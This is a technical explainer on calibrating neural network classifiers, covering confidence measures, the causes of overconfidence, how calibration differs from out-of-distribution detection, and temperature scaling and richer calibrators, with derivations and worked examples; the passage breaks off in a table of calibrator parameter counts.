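# Calibrating neural networks on validation data: reducing overconfidence and choosing the data

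## Overconfidence and the two jobs validation data are given

In machine learning, calibration is how closely a classifier's probabilities match how often its predictions are right. The idea comes from forecasting. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, in many cases because they are overconfident. Engineers usually correct this after training by fitting a small adjustment on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. They also use validation data to tune detectors that flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. These two uses call for different data.

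### From logits to confidence

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network that classifies images as cat, dog or horse computes the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the class it predicts, is 84.4%.

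Confidence depends only on the differences between logits. If $\Delta_j$ is the lead of the predicted class over class $j$, then confidence equals $1/(1 + \sum_j e^{-\Delta_j})$. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), a paper on the side effects of more efficient training, uses this form to explain miscalibration. In the example, the leads are 2 and 3. Doubling all three logits doubles both leads and raises the confidence from 84.4% to 98.0%, although the photograph and the prediction, "cat", are unchanged. The softmax itself does not tie the size of the logits to the chance of being right.

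### Calibration and its measures

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work follows. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. A network is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The network is overconfident where its accuracy is lower than its confidence, and underconfident where its accuracy is higher. This condition concerns only the predicted class. In *CalArena*, a large comparison of calibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from full calibration, which requires the probability of every class to match that class's frequency. They also note that the same network can be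 overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the definition into a number. An engineer sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

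Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 95%, of which 51 (85%) are right. The second holds 40 with a mean confidence of 60%, of which 28 (70%) are right. Both gaps are 10 points, so the ECE is 10%. Because the ECE uses absolute gaps, it doesn't show that the first bin is overconfident and the second underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a signed measure, mean confidence minus accuracy, which here is only 81% − 79% = 2 points. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

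Two other measures score the probabilities directly. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Training usually minimises this same quantity, under the name cross-entropy. For the photograph above, it is 0.17 if the animal is a cat, 2.17 if it is a dog and 3.17 if it is a horse. A confident mistake can make the NLL arbitrarily large. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the probabilities and an ideal answer, which puts 1 on the true class and 0 on the rest. For the photograph, it is 0.04 if the animal is a cat and 1.50 if it is a dog, and it cannot exceed 2.

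Both scores are lowest on average when the probabilities are the true ones. Unlike ECE, they also penalise a classifier that cannot tell the classes apart. The *CalArena* study points out that a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the overall class frequencies is roughly calibrated but has no practical use.

### Where overconfidence comes from

Guo and colleagues made the problem widely known by comparing an old network with a newer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%, with confidence well above accuracy. They then varied four features of networks and their training:

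- Depth and width. In ResNets on CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially as they added layers, or filters within each layer, even though the extra capacity could reduce classification error.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier. A six-layer network with it was slightly more accurate and worse calibrated than the same network without it.
- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Less of it meant worse calibration, and calibration went on improving with more of it well after accuracy had peaked.

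Guo and colleagues said they could not claim causation. Their most telling evidence is a single training run of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, test error and test NLL dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, error fell from 29% to 27% but NLL rose, which means the network's probabilities got worse even as it classified more images correctly.

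The formula for confidence suggests why networks become overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the NLL by widening the leads of the correct classes, which raises confidence. This does no harm on the training examples, where nearly all the predictions are right, but the network also becomes more confident in its wrong predictions on new examples. *No Free Efficiency* presents this account as idealised, since it holds most cleanly for data that the network can separate perfectly.

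In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) describe the same conflict more generally. They split the expected loss into calibration error, which the best possible correction of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which remains and reflects how well the network distinguishes the classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, they found that the two errors reach their lowest points at different epochs. Stopping when validation loss is lowest is therefore a compromise that minimizes neither. They propose choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error and correcting the calibration afterwards. On this view, the late training in the 2017 experiment was worthwhile, provided that someone then corrected the probabilities.

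The findings about architecture have held up less well than the account of training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general trend among its image models for newer or more accurate networks to be worse calibrated, and two designs without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the newer networks ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). The paper did not isolate the cause, which could be the architecture, the large pretraining datasets or the heavier regularisation.

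When language models state their confidence in words, the figure does not come from a softmax over classes. The models tested in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* gave an average confidence of 88% and answered 79% of the questions correctly. An engineer cannot tell from a model's age or accuracy whether it is overconfident or underconfident, and has to measure this on data the model did not train on.

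### Familiar, shifted and novel inputs

A calibration measurement holds for the kind of input it was made on. Familiar inputs, called in-distribution (ID), come from the same distribution as the training data. Shifted inputs differ in appearance or source, like a blurred photograph of a dog or a scan from another hospital's machine, but they belong to a known class and so still have a right answer. Novel inputs, like an airplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs, belong to none of the known classes, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

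Researchers have used "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for both departures from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates them into covariate shift (a known class that looks different) and semantic shift (a new class). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for detectors, counts the blurred dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still on the list of classes. From here on, OOD means novel.

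Novel inputs that are far from the training data are easier to detect than those near it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes include airplanes, birds and trucks, photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, count as near in the benchmark, and handwritten digits count as far.

A novelty detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and treats the input as novel if $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. The simplest score measures low confidence, for example as one minus the highest softmax probability. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The AUROC is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

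### Four sets of data

A project that both calibrates a classifier and builds a detector needs four sets of examples.

| Set | What it holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Labelled familiar inputs | Setting the network's weights |
| Calibration set | Other labelled familiar inputs | Fitting the correction to the probabilities |
| Tuning set | Familiar inputs, with novel ones or stand-ins for them | Choosing the detector's settings |
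| Test set | Fresh examples, including novel classes absent from tuning | Measuring the result |

The calibration set has to be separate from the training set because a network can look calibrated on examples it has already fitted. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights. With one optimiser, Muon, the ECE on the training data fell almost to zero while the ECE on the test data stayed high. A correction fitted on those training data would have had almost nothing to correct. It could even make overconfidence worse. If every training prediction is right, more confidence always lowers the NLL, so the fit pushes confidence towards 100%.

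A correction must also be tested on examples that were not used to fit it, because it can match chance patterns in its calibration set. Hekler and colleagues fitted their corrections on a random 10% of the ImageNet validation images and tested them on the other 90%. When they tested on artificially corrupted copies of the images, they left out every copy of a calibration image.

Detectors of novel images should also be tuned on data separate from the test set, but for years many were not. According to Zhang and colleagues, several well-known earlier papers chose their detectors' settings using the test examples, which makes results look better than they would be in use. For CIFAR-10, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues sets aside 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 novel ones for tuning. The novel images come from 20 classes of another collection, Tiny ImageNet, and none of those classes appears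 among the novel test images. Holding back different photographs of the same classes would be a weaker safeguard, because the detector would then be tested on kinds of novelty it had already been tuned on.

The tuning set can contain novel inputs, but the calibration set cannot, because fitting a correction by NLL requires each example's true class, and a novel input belongs to none of the classes the network can predict. The familiar half of the tuning set could in principle come from the calibration set, but the threshold would then be chosen on examples already used to fit the correction, whose confidences would be better fitted than those of new inputs.

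Engineers with little data relax some of these separations. Guo and colleagues allow the same data to be used for choosing the network's settings and for calibration. In experiments on tabular data, Berta and colleagues used 16% of each dataset to choose settings, decide when to stop training and fit the correction, and kept a separate 20% for the test. The risk of reusing data is small when the correction has one parameter, as in temperature scaling, the most common method, and it grows with the number of parameters.

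### One number for two purposes

Calibration makes confidence match accuracy on familiar inputs. Novelty detection scores inputs so that novel ones can be told apart from familiar ones. Because confidence can serve as that score, some papers assume that improving one improves the other. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) states this assumption directly, saying that "the well-calibrated network should produce low probability for OOD". *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), a paper on novelty detection, includes it in a definition, calling confidence well calibrated if it is low for both wrong predictions and novel inputs.

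Calibration is formally defined over the distribution of familiar inputs, so it doesn't constrain a classifier's confidence on novel ones. A classifier of cats and dogs could satisfy the definition exactly and still label every airplane a cat or a dog with 99% confidence.

Good detection does not imply calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every confidence would keep the order and the AUROC the same, but a calibrated confidence of 80% would become 64%, which is too low. Calibration does not imply good detection either. A classifier that always predicts the class frequencies is calibrated, but its AUROC is 50% because every input gets the same score.

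Li and colleagues trace the confusion to two kinds of uncertainty, one about which known class an input belongs to and the other about whether it belongs to any known class. A photograph from a known class can be ambiguous between a cat and a dog. Confidence of 50% is then correct, but a detector that relies on confidence may wrongly flag the photograph as novel. A novel input can receive high confidence if it has the features that separate one known class from another.

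Li and colleagues tested a related failure by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, since nothing in its training had required it to tell the two apart. A detector based on distance between features reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Confidence is computed from the same features, so a better calibrator could not have recovered the missing distinction. They conclude that detecting novelty with a classifier trained only on familiar data is misconceived. That is a strong conclusion given that such detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks, but the dog example shows that their success depends on which novel inputs they are given.

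This dependence means that the two jobs differ in how their data can be chosen. Calibration concerns averages over familiar inputs, so the natural evidence for it is a random sample of those inputs, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. Zhang and colleagues define the novel classes as all labels outside the known list, which for CIFAR-10 means everything except its ten classes, including apples and mountains. Nobody can draw a random sample of novel inputs, because nobody knows how often each of these classes will appear in use.

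Theorists have studied algorithms that see only familiar examples and must then sort a mixture of familiar and novel ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no algorithm can learn to do this for every possible pair of familiar and novel distributions. The proof relies on a pair in which the same input is sometimes familiar and sometimes novel. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that the task can remain impossible even when the two distributions never overlap, because infinitely many pairs fit any finite sample of familiar data.

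Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results all need further assumptions. For instance, an algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs if they always lie more than some fixed distance from familiar ones, but the number of examples it needs may have no fixed limit unless the familiar data are also confined to a bounded region. They think it plausible that practical detectors work because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties like these.

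A detector therefore depends on some assumption about what novel inputs look like, and an engineer who tunes it on particular novel examples is making such an assumption. Tack and colleagues warn that these examples may bias the detector because the space of possible novel inputs is so large. Leaving them out removes that source of bias but also the only direct evidence of how the detector treats novel inputs. This leaves open which data an engineer should use to tune a detector for inputs that nobody can sample in advance.

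## Fitting a temperature on held-out data

Calibration is the easier of the two jobs because an engineer can sample the inputs it concerns. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature. Guo and colleagues made it popular for neural networks in 2017. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), a study of the method's mathematics, reports that the statistician David Cox had used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether two-class probabilities were calibrated.

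### The procedure

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it once on every input in the calibration set, and store the logits with the true labels.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on these stored values.
4. In use, divide the logits of each new input by this $T$ before applying the softmax.

The corrected probability of class $k$ is then

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

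A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature lowers confidence by shrinking the gaps between the predicted class's logit and the others, and a lower temperature raises it by widening them. For the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 gives logits of 2, 1 and 0.5, and confidence in "cat" falls from 84.4% to 62.9%. As $T$ grows without limit, the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$, and as $T$ shrinks to zero, confidence approaches 100%.

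The third step takes little compute because the network does not have to run again. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. An engineer who can see only a model's probabilities can use their logarithms instead of the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that the result is identical, because the two differ by a constant that cancels in the softmax.

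### Why there is one best temperature

The mathematics is simpler in terms of $b = 1/T$. For $n$ calibration examples with logits $z_{ik}$ and true classes $y_i$, the NLL is

$$L(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{b z_{ik}} - b\, z_{i y_i}\right]$$

Its slope is

$$L'(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\, z_{ik} - z_{i y_i}\right]$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the corrected probability of class $k$ for example $i$. Differentiating again gives

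$$L''(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\, z_{ik}^2 - \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\, z_{ik}\Big)^2\right]$$

Each bracket in the last line is the variance of an example's logits when its class is random with probabilities $p_{ik}$. A variance cannot be negative, so $L$ is convex, and any point where its slope is zero is a minimum. At that point,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

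The left side is the mean logit of the true class, and the right side is what that mean would be if the true classes occurred with the corrected probabilities. In an overconfident network, the right side starts out too large because the probabilities put nearly all their weight on the top logit, while the true class sometimes has a lower one. Raising $T$ moves weight to the lower logits until the two sides are equal.

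Whether such a point exists depends on the network's mistakes. When $b$ is zero, all classes have equal weight, and the slope is negative for any network that gives the true class an above-average logit overall. As $b$ grows, the weight concentrates on the top logit, and the slope approaches the mean gap between the top logit and the true class's logit. If the network misclassified at least one calibration example, this gap is positive and the slope crosses zero exactly once.

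If the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the slope stays negative, so the fitted temperature falls to zero and every prediction gets a confidence of 100%. Mattei and Loureiro think the most likely cause is a calibration set that is too small. A network that is right 98% of the time has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples. One remedy they give is to forbid temperatures below 1 so that the fit can't raise confidence, but this would also stop it from correcting underconfident networks such as ConvNeXt. Another, from Berta and colleagues, is a form of Laplace smoothing, which in effect adds a little imaginary evidence of error.

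The loss is convex in $b$ but not in $T$. Berta and colleagues point out in their work on early stopping that most software still minimises over $T$ with a general-purpose optimiser, whose step sizes sometimes lead to a poor answer. They instead find the zero of $L'(b)$ by bisection, halving an interval until it is small enough. On tabular data, this was faster than four existing programs and gave an equal or lower test loss.

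### A worked example

Suppose a two-class network gives the predicted class a lead of exactly 4 on each of 1,000 calibration inputs. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98.2%, every time. It is right on 880 of them, so its accuracy is 88%. Writing $\sigma(x)$ for $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the loss and its slope are

$$L(b) = 0.88\log(1+e^{-4b}) + 0.12\log(1+e^{4b}), \qquad L'(b) = 4\,[\sigma(4b) - 0.88]$$

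The slope is zero when $\sigma(4/T) = 0.88$, so $4/T = \ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 1.99$ and $T \approx 2.01$. Dividing the lead by 2.01 lowers confidence to 88%. The NLL falls from 0.498 to 0.367, and the ECE on these inputs falls from 10.2% to zero.

The balance condition gives the same answer. Only differences between logits matter, so we can set the predicted class's logit to 4 and the other's to 0. The mean logit of the true class is then 0.88 × 4 = 3.52. The network's probabilities imply a mean of 0.982 × 4 = 3.93 before the correction and 3.52 after it.

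### What the temperature changes and what it leaves alone

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction of the logits preserves the predicted class for every input. More flexible linear methods, such as matrix and vector scaling, can therefore change some predictions.

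Temperature scaling also applies the same rule to every input, whether the prediction is right or wrong. In the example, confidence falls from 98.2% to 88% for both the 120 mistakes and the 880 correct predictions. For a new input with a lead of 8, it would fall from 99.97% to 98.2%, and for one with a lead of 1, from 73.1% to 62.2%. The method brings average confidence closer to the accuracy but adds no information about which predictions are wrong.

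With two classes, the inputs also keep their order when ranked by confidence, but with more classes they may not. For example, suppose one input's top logit exceeds that of one other class by 1, with the rest negligible, and another input's top logit exceeds those of nine other classes by 3.5 each. Their confidences are 73% and 79%. At a temperature of 2 they become 62% and 39%, because the nine weak classes together gain more probability than the single strong one. Designers of novelty detectors use this effect, with temperatures far higher than calibration needs.

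The temperature also does not preserve the average probability of each class over a dataset. It flattens the probabilities for each input, but Mattei and Loureiro warn that the averages can move in unexpected ways. An engineer who uses a classifier to estimate how common each class is should check those averages again after fitting.

### Other ways to choose the temperature

Since the aim is calibration, another option is to choose the $T$ with the lowest ECE. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes temperature scaling this way, and the experiments in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) did it with 2,000 validation examples and ten bins. But the ECE jumps whenever a change in $T$ moves a prediction from one bin to the next, so its curve can have several low points, and the best $T$ depends on the bins. With few examples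 per bin, the search can also select a temperature that only cancels chance differences between accuracy and confidence.

A third criterion is to match the averages. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the $T$ at which mean confidence on the validation data equals accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k\, p_{ik}(T) = \text{accuracy}$$

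Mean confidence falls steadily from 100% towards $1/K$ as $T$ rises, so exactly one temperature makes it equal to accuracy, as long as accuracy lies between those limits. In the worked example, this temperature is again 2.01 because all the leads are equal.

The two criteria differ when the lead varies between inputs. Suppose 500 of the inputs have a lead of 2 and the model is right on 80% of them, while the other 500 have a lead of 6 and the model is right on 96%. Overall accuracy is still 88%.

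| Criterion | $T$ | Confidence at lead 2 (accuracy 80%) | Confidence at lead 6 (accuracy 96%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Lowest NLL | 1.70 | 76.5% | 97.2% |
| Expectation consistency | 1.57 | 78.1% | 97.9% |

No single temperature is right for both groups. Fitting by NLL comes closer on the inputs with large leads, because an error there increases the NLL more. Expectation consistency weights all inputs equally and leaves the two groups with gaps of 1.9 points in opposite directions, which cancel in the average.

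On real networks, the choice between NLL and expectation consistency makes little difference. Clarté and colleagues compared them on eight image classifiers. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, fitting by NLL gave a temperature of 1.73 and reduced the ECE from 14% to 2.6%, while expectation consistency gave 1.79 and 2.2%. Across the eight classifiers, the ECE with expectation consistency was equal to that with NLL or lower by at most half a percentage point, and the Brier scores were almost the same. In six of the eight, NLL fitting gave the lower temperature and so left mean confidence slightly above accuracy on the validation data.

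They also plotted ECE against temperature and found that neither criterion gave an ECE close to the minimum. They do not consider this a fault, because a useless classifier can also have a low ECE.

Replacing the labels of some classes with random ones in the validation and test data, which affected about 10% of examples, produced larger differences. Expectation consistency then had a lower ECE than fitting by NLL in six of eight cases. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, fitting by NLL raised the ECE from 8.3% to 10.7%, while expectation consistency lowered it to 7.5%. The random labels had turned many confident predictions into errors, which weigh heavily in the NLL. Fitting by NLL therefore gave a temperature of 2.69, compared with 2.23 for expectation consistency. At 2.69, mean confidence on the validation data was below accuracy.

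Expectation consistency therefore seems safer when some labels are unreliable, but it can miss overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel in the average. In the earlier example of two bins with gaps of 10 points, mean confidence was only 2 points above accuracy, so matching the averages would have changed very little. NLL remains a reasonable default. A large difference between the temperatures fitted by the two methods is a sign that a single temperature does not describe the miscalibration well.

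### Results on images and documents

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of network and dataset, covering photographs, news articles and film reviews. For CIFAR-100, they trained on 45,000 images, fitted $T$ on 5,000 and measured the ECE with 15 bins on 10,000 test images. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and its NLL from 1.498 to 1.044, and left its test error unchanged at 27.83%.

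| Dataset | Network | Calibration examples | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 5,000 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 5,000 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 5,000 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 25,000 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (articles) | DAN-3 | 2,259 | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (articles) | DAN-3 | 1,097 | 0.85% | 0.91% |

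The ECE fell in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception was Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated, though the NLL improved slightly. The small values in the last column are less certain than they look. Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that an ECE of about 1.2% on CIFAR-100 is below the statistical noise of the measurement. This makes comparisons between methods that both end up near 1% less reliable, but it doesn't change the conclusion that the temperature removed most of an ECE of 16.53%.

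Berta and colleagues describe a case in which a single number, the temperature, removes all the calibration error. In this case, the two classes are equally common and their inputs follow bell curves of the same shape, centred at opposite points. A linear classifier can then be wrong about the direction that separates the classes and about the scale of its logits, and rescaling the logits completely corrects the error in scale. Real networks do not meet these conditions exactly, but the case fits the explanation that overconfidence results from leads that kept growing late in training.

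All these results depend on Guo and colleagues' stated assumption that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. The fitted temperature depends on how often predictions with given leads were right in the calibration set. If inputs with a lead of 4 were right only 70% of the time in use, the worked example would need a temperature of 4.72. The fitted 2.01 would leave the network overconfident by 18 points, and nothing in the calibration data would reveal this.

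### Which examples to use, and how many

Calibrating on the same validation set used to choose the network's settings saves data but adds a small bias. The chosen version did well on those examples partly by luck, so its accuracy on them is slightly higher than its accuracy on new inputs. If selection had raised validation accuracy in the worked example from 88% to 89%, the fitted temperature would be 1.91 instead of 2.01, and confidence on new inputs would be 1 percentage point too high. The error is likely to be larger after comparing hundreds of versions on a small set, so an engineer who has done this should keep separate data for calibration.

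Berta and colleagues fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the version of the network with the lowest validation NLL after temperature scaling.

Reusing the training data is riskier. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) bounds the resulting bias for a binning-based calibrator. The bound has an extra term for how strongly the network has overfitted.

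Some public datasets have only a training set and a test set. If some training examples are held out for calibration, the network is no longer comparable with those trained on the full training set. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha and colleagues (2020) instead split the test set in half. They fit the temperature on one half, score the network on the other, swap the halves, and average the results over five random splits. This suits research comparisons, which need a fair score rather than a temperature to deploy.

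The number of examples determines how far chance can move the fitted temperature. The information that each example carries about $b$ is the variance in the formula for $L''(b)$. If the corrected probabilities are right, the standard error of $b$ is therefore about $1/\sqrt{n\,L''(b)}$, and quadrupling the data halves it. In the worked example the variance is 16 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 1.69, which gives these approximate 95% ranges:

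| Calibration examples | Fitted $T$ | Corrected confidence (true accuracy 88%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 to 2.9 | 80% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 86% to 90% |
| 10,000 | 1.95 to 2.07 | 87.3% to 88.6% |

Temperature scaling needs fairly little data on real networks. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Tomani, Cremers and Buettner, 2021) found that it still worked well on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 with a tenth of the usual validation set.

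Taking a larger calibration set out of the training data leaves fewer examples for training. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested groups of networks with averaged predictions and found that small validation sets gave unstable temperatures, while large ones made the networks themselves worse. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports that, with a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, the ECE after temperature scaling stopped falling at a moderate validation size. At that size, chance has little effect on $T$, and most of the remaining error is of a kind that no single temperature can correct, like the opposite gaps at leads of 2 and 6.

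## Choosing a richer calibrator and enough data for it

In the earlier example, inputs with a lead of 2 needed a temperature of 1.44 and those with a lead of 6 needed 1.89. Other calibrators have more parameters, from two to about a million. Each extra parameter lets a calibrator correct another kind of error, but also gives it another way to fit chance patterns in the calibration set.

### Formulas for two classes

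With two classes, a calibrator only has to correct the probability $p$ of one of them, called the positive class. The formulas are simplest in log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equal the positive class's logit minus the other's. Temperature scaling computes $\sigma(z/T)$, so a predicted probability of 50% stays at 50% whatever the temperature $T$.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, the support vector machine, adds a constant:

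$$q = \sigma(az + b)$$

If only 30% of the inputs that the model scores at 50% are positive, $b = -0.85$ lowers those predictions to 30%. The second parameter, $b$, removes a bias towards one class. Some software, including scikit-learn, applies the formula to the probability $p$ instead of the logit $z$, which works less well.

Two other formulas have three parameters each:

$$\text{Beta calibration:} \quad q = \sigma(a \ln p - b \ln(1-p) + c)$$

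$$\text{Quadratic scaling:} \quad q = \sigma(\gamma z^2 + \alpha z + \beta)$$

Beta calibration can correct probabilities near 0 and near 1 by different amounts. If its parameters $a$ and $b$ are equal, it is the same as Platt scaling on the log-odds.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, derived the quadratic formula from a simple model. Suppose that the log-odds follow a bell curve within each class, with means $m_+$ and $m_-$ and standard deviations $s_+$ and $s_-$, and that the classes make up shares $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ of the inputs. Bayes' theorem then gives exactly the quadratic form, with

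$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2s_-^2} - \frac{1}{2s_+^2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{m_+}{s_+^2} - \frac{m_-}{s_-^2}, \qquad \beta = \ln\frac{\pi_+ s_-}{\pi_- s_+} + \frac{m_-^2}{2s_-^2} - \frac{m_+^2}{2s_+^2}$$

If the two spreads are equal, $\gamma$ is zero and Platt scaling is enough. Temperature scaling also requires $\beta$ to be zero, which happens when the classes are equally common and their means are opposite. Berta and colleagues see no reason to expect this in practice.

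When the two classes' log-odds have unequal spreads, an input with higher log-odds can be less likely to be positive. Suppose the classes are equally common, and the network's log-odds are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for the positive class, and mean −2 and standard deviation 2 for the negative class. An input with log-odds of 2 is then positive with probability 94%, but one with log-odds of 6 only with probability 67%, because the negative class's density falls more slowly between those values. Quadratic scaling can represent this reversal, but beta calibration can't, because it is designed so that the corrected probability never falls as $p$ rises.

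### Bins, steps and curves

Other calibrators assume no formula for the correction and estimate it from frequencies in the calibration set. Histogram binning divides the range of $p$ into bins, often ten, with either equal widths or equal numbers of examples. It replaces every probability in a bin with the fraction of that bin's calibration examples that are positive, so it has one parameter per bin.

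Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it chooses the number and position of the steps from the data and never lets the function decrease. Suppose six calibration inputs, in increasing order of $p$, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the corrected probabilities become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Any new input that scores at least as high as the fifth gets a probability of 100%, and if its label is 0, the NLL is infinite.

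A variant, centred isotonic regression, places each step's value at the middle of the step and joins these points with straight lines, so most distinct probabilities stay distinct. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve $S$ by minimising the loss plus a penalty on curvature, $\lambda \int S''(x)^2\,dx$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a straighter curve with fewer effective parameters.

Frequencies are noisy in small samples. With 250 calibration examples in ten equal bins, each bin holds 25, and if a bin's true frequency is 80%, its observed frequency has a standard error of 8 percentage points. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) used calibration sets of 200 to 264 examples and found that isotonic regression fitted local noise. It credits Platt scaling's restricted form with protecting against this.

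### From two classes to many

Any two-class calibrator can handle $K$ classes if the engineer fits it once per class, treating all other classes as negative, and then divides the results by their sum. This one-versus-rest method is simple, but it can distort the ratios between classes because each fit ignores the others.

Vector scaling and matrix scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced alongside temperature scaling, correct all the classes together. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and constant:

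$$q_k = \frac{e^{a_k z_k + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j z_j + b_j}}$$

Matrix scaling computes $\text{softmax}(Wz + b)$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix, so the corrected logit of "cat" can depend on the logit of "dog". The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) likens it to adding another fully connected layer to the network. Ensemble temperature scaling is a more modest extension that mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes:

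$$q_k = w_1\, p_k(T) + w_2\, p_k + \frac{w_3}{K}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

| Calibrator | Parameters | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vector scaling, or Platt one-versus-rest | $2K$ | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
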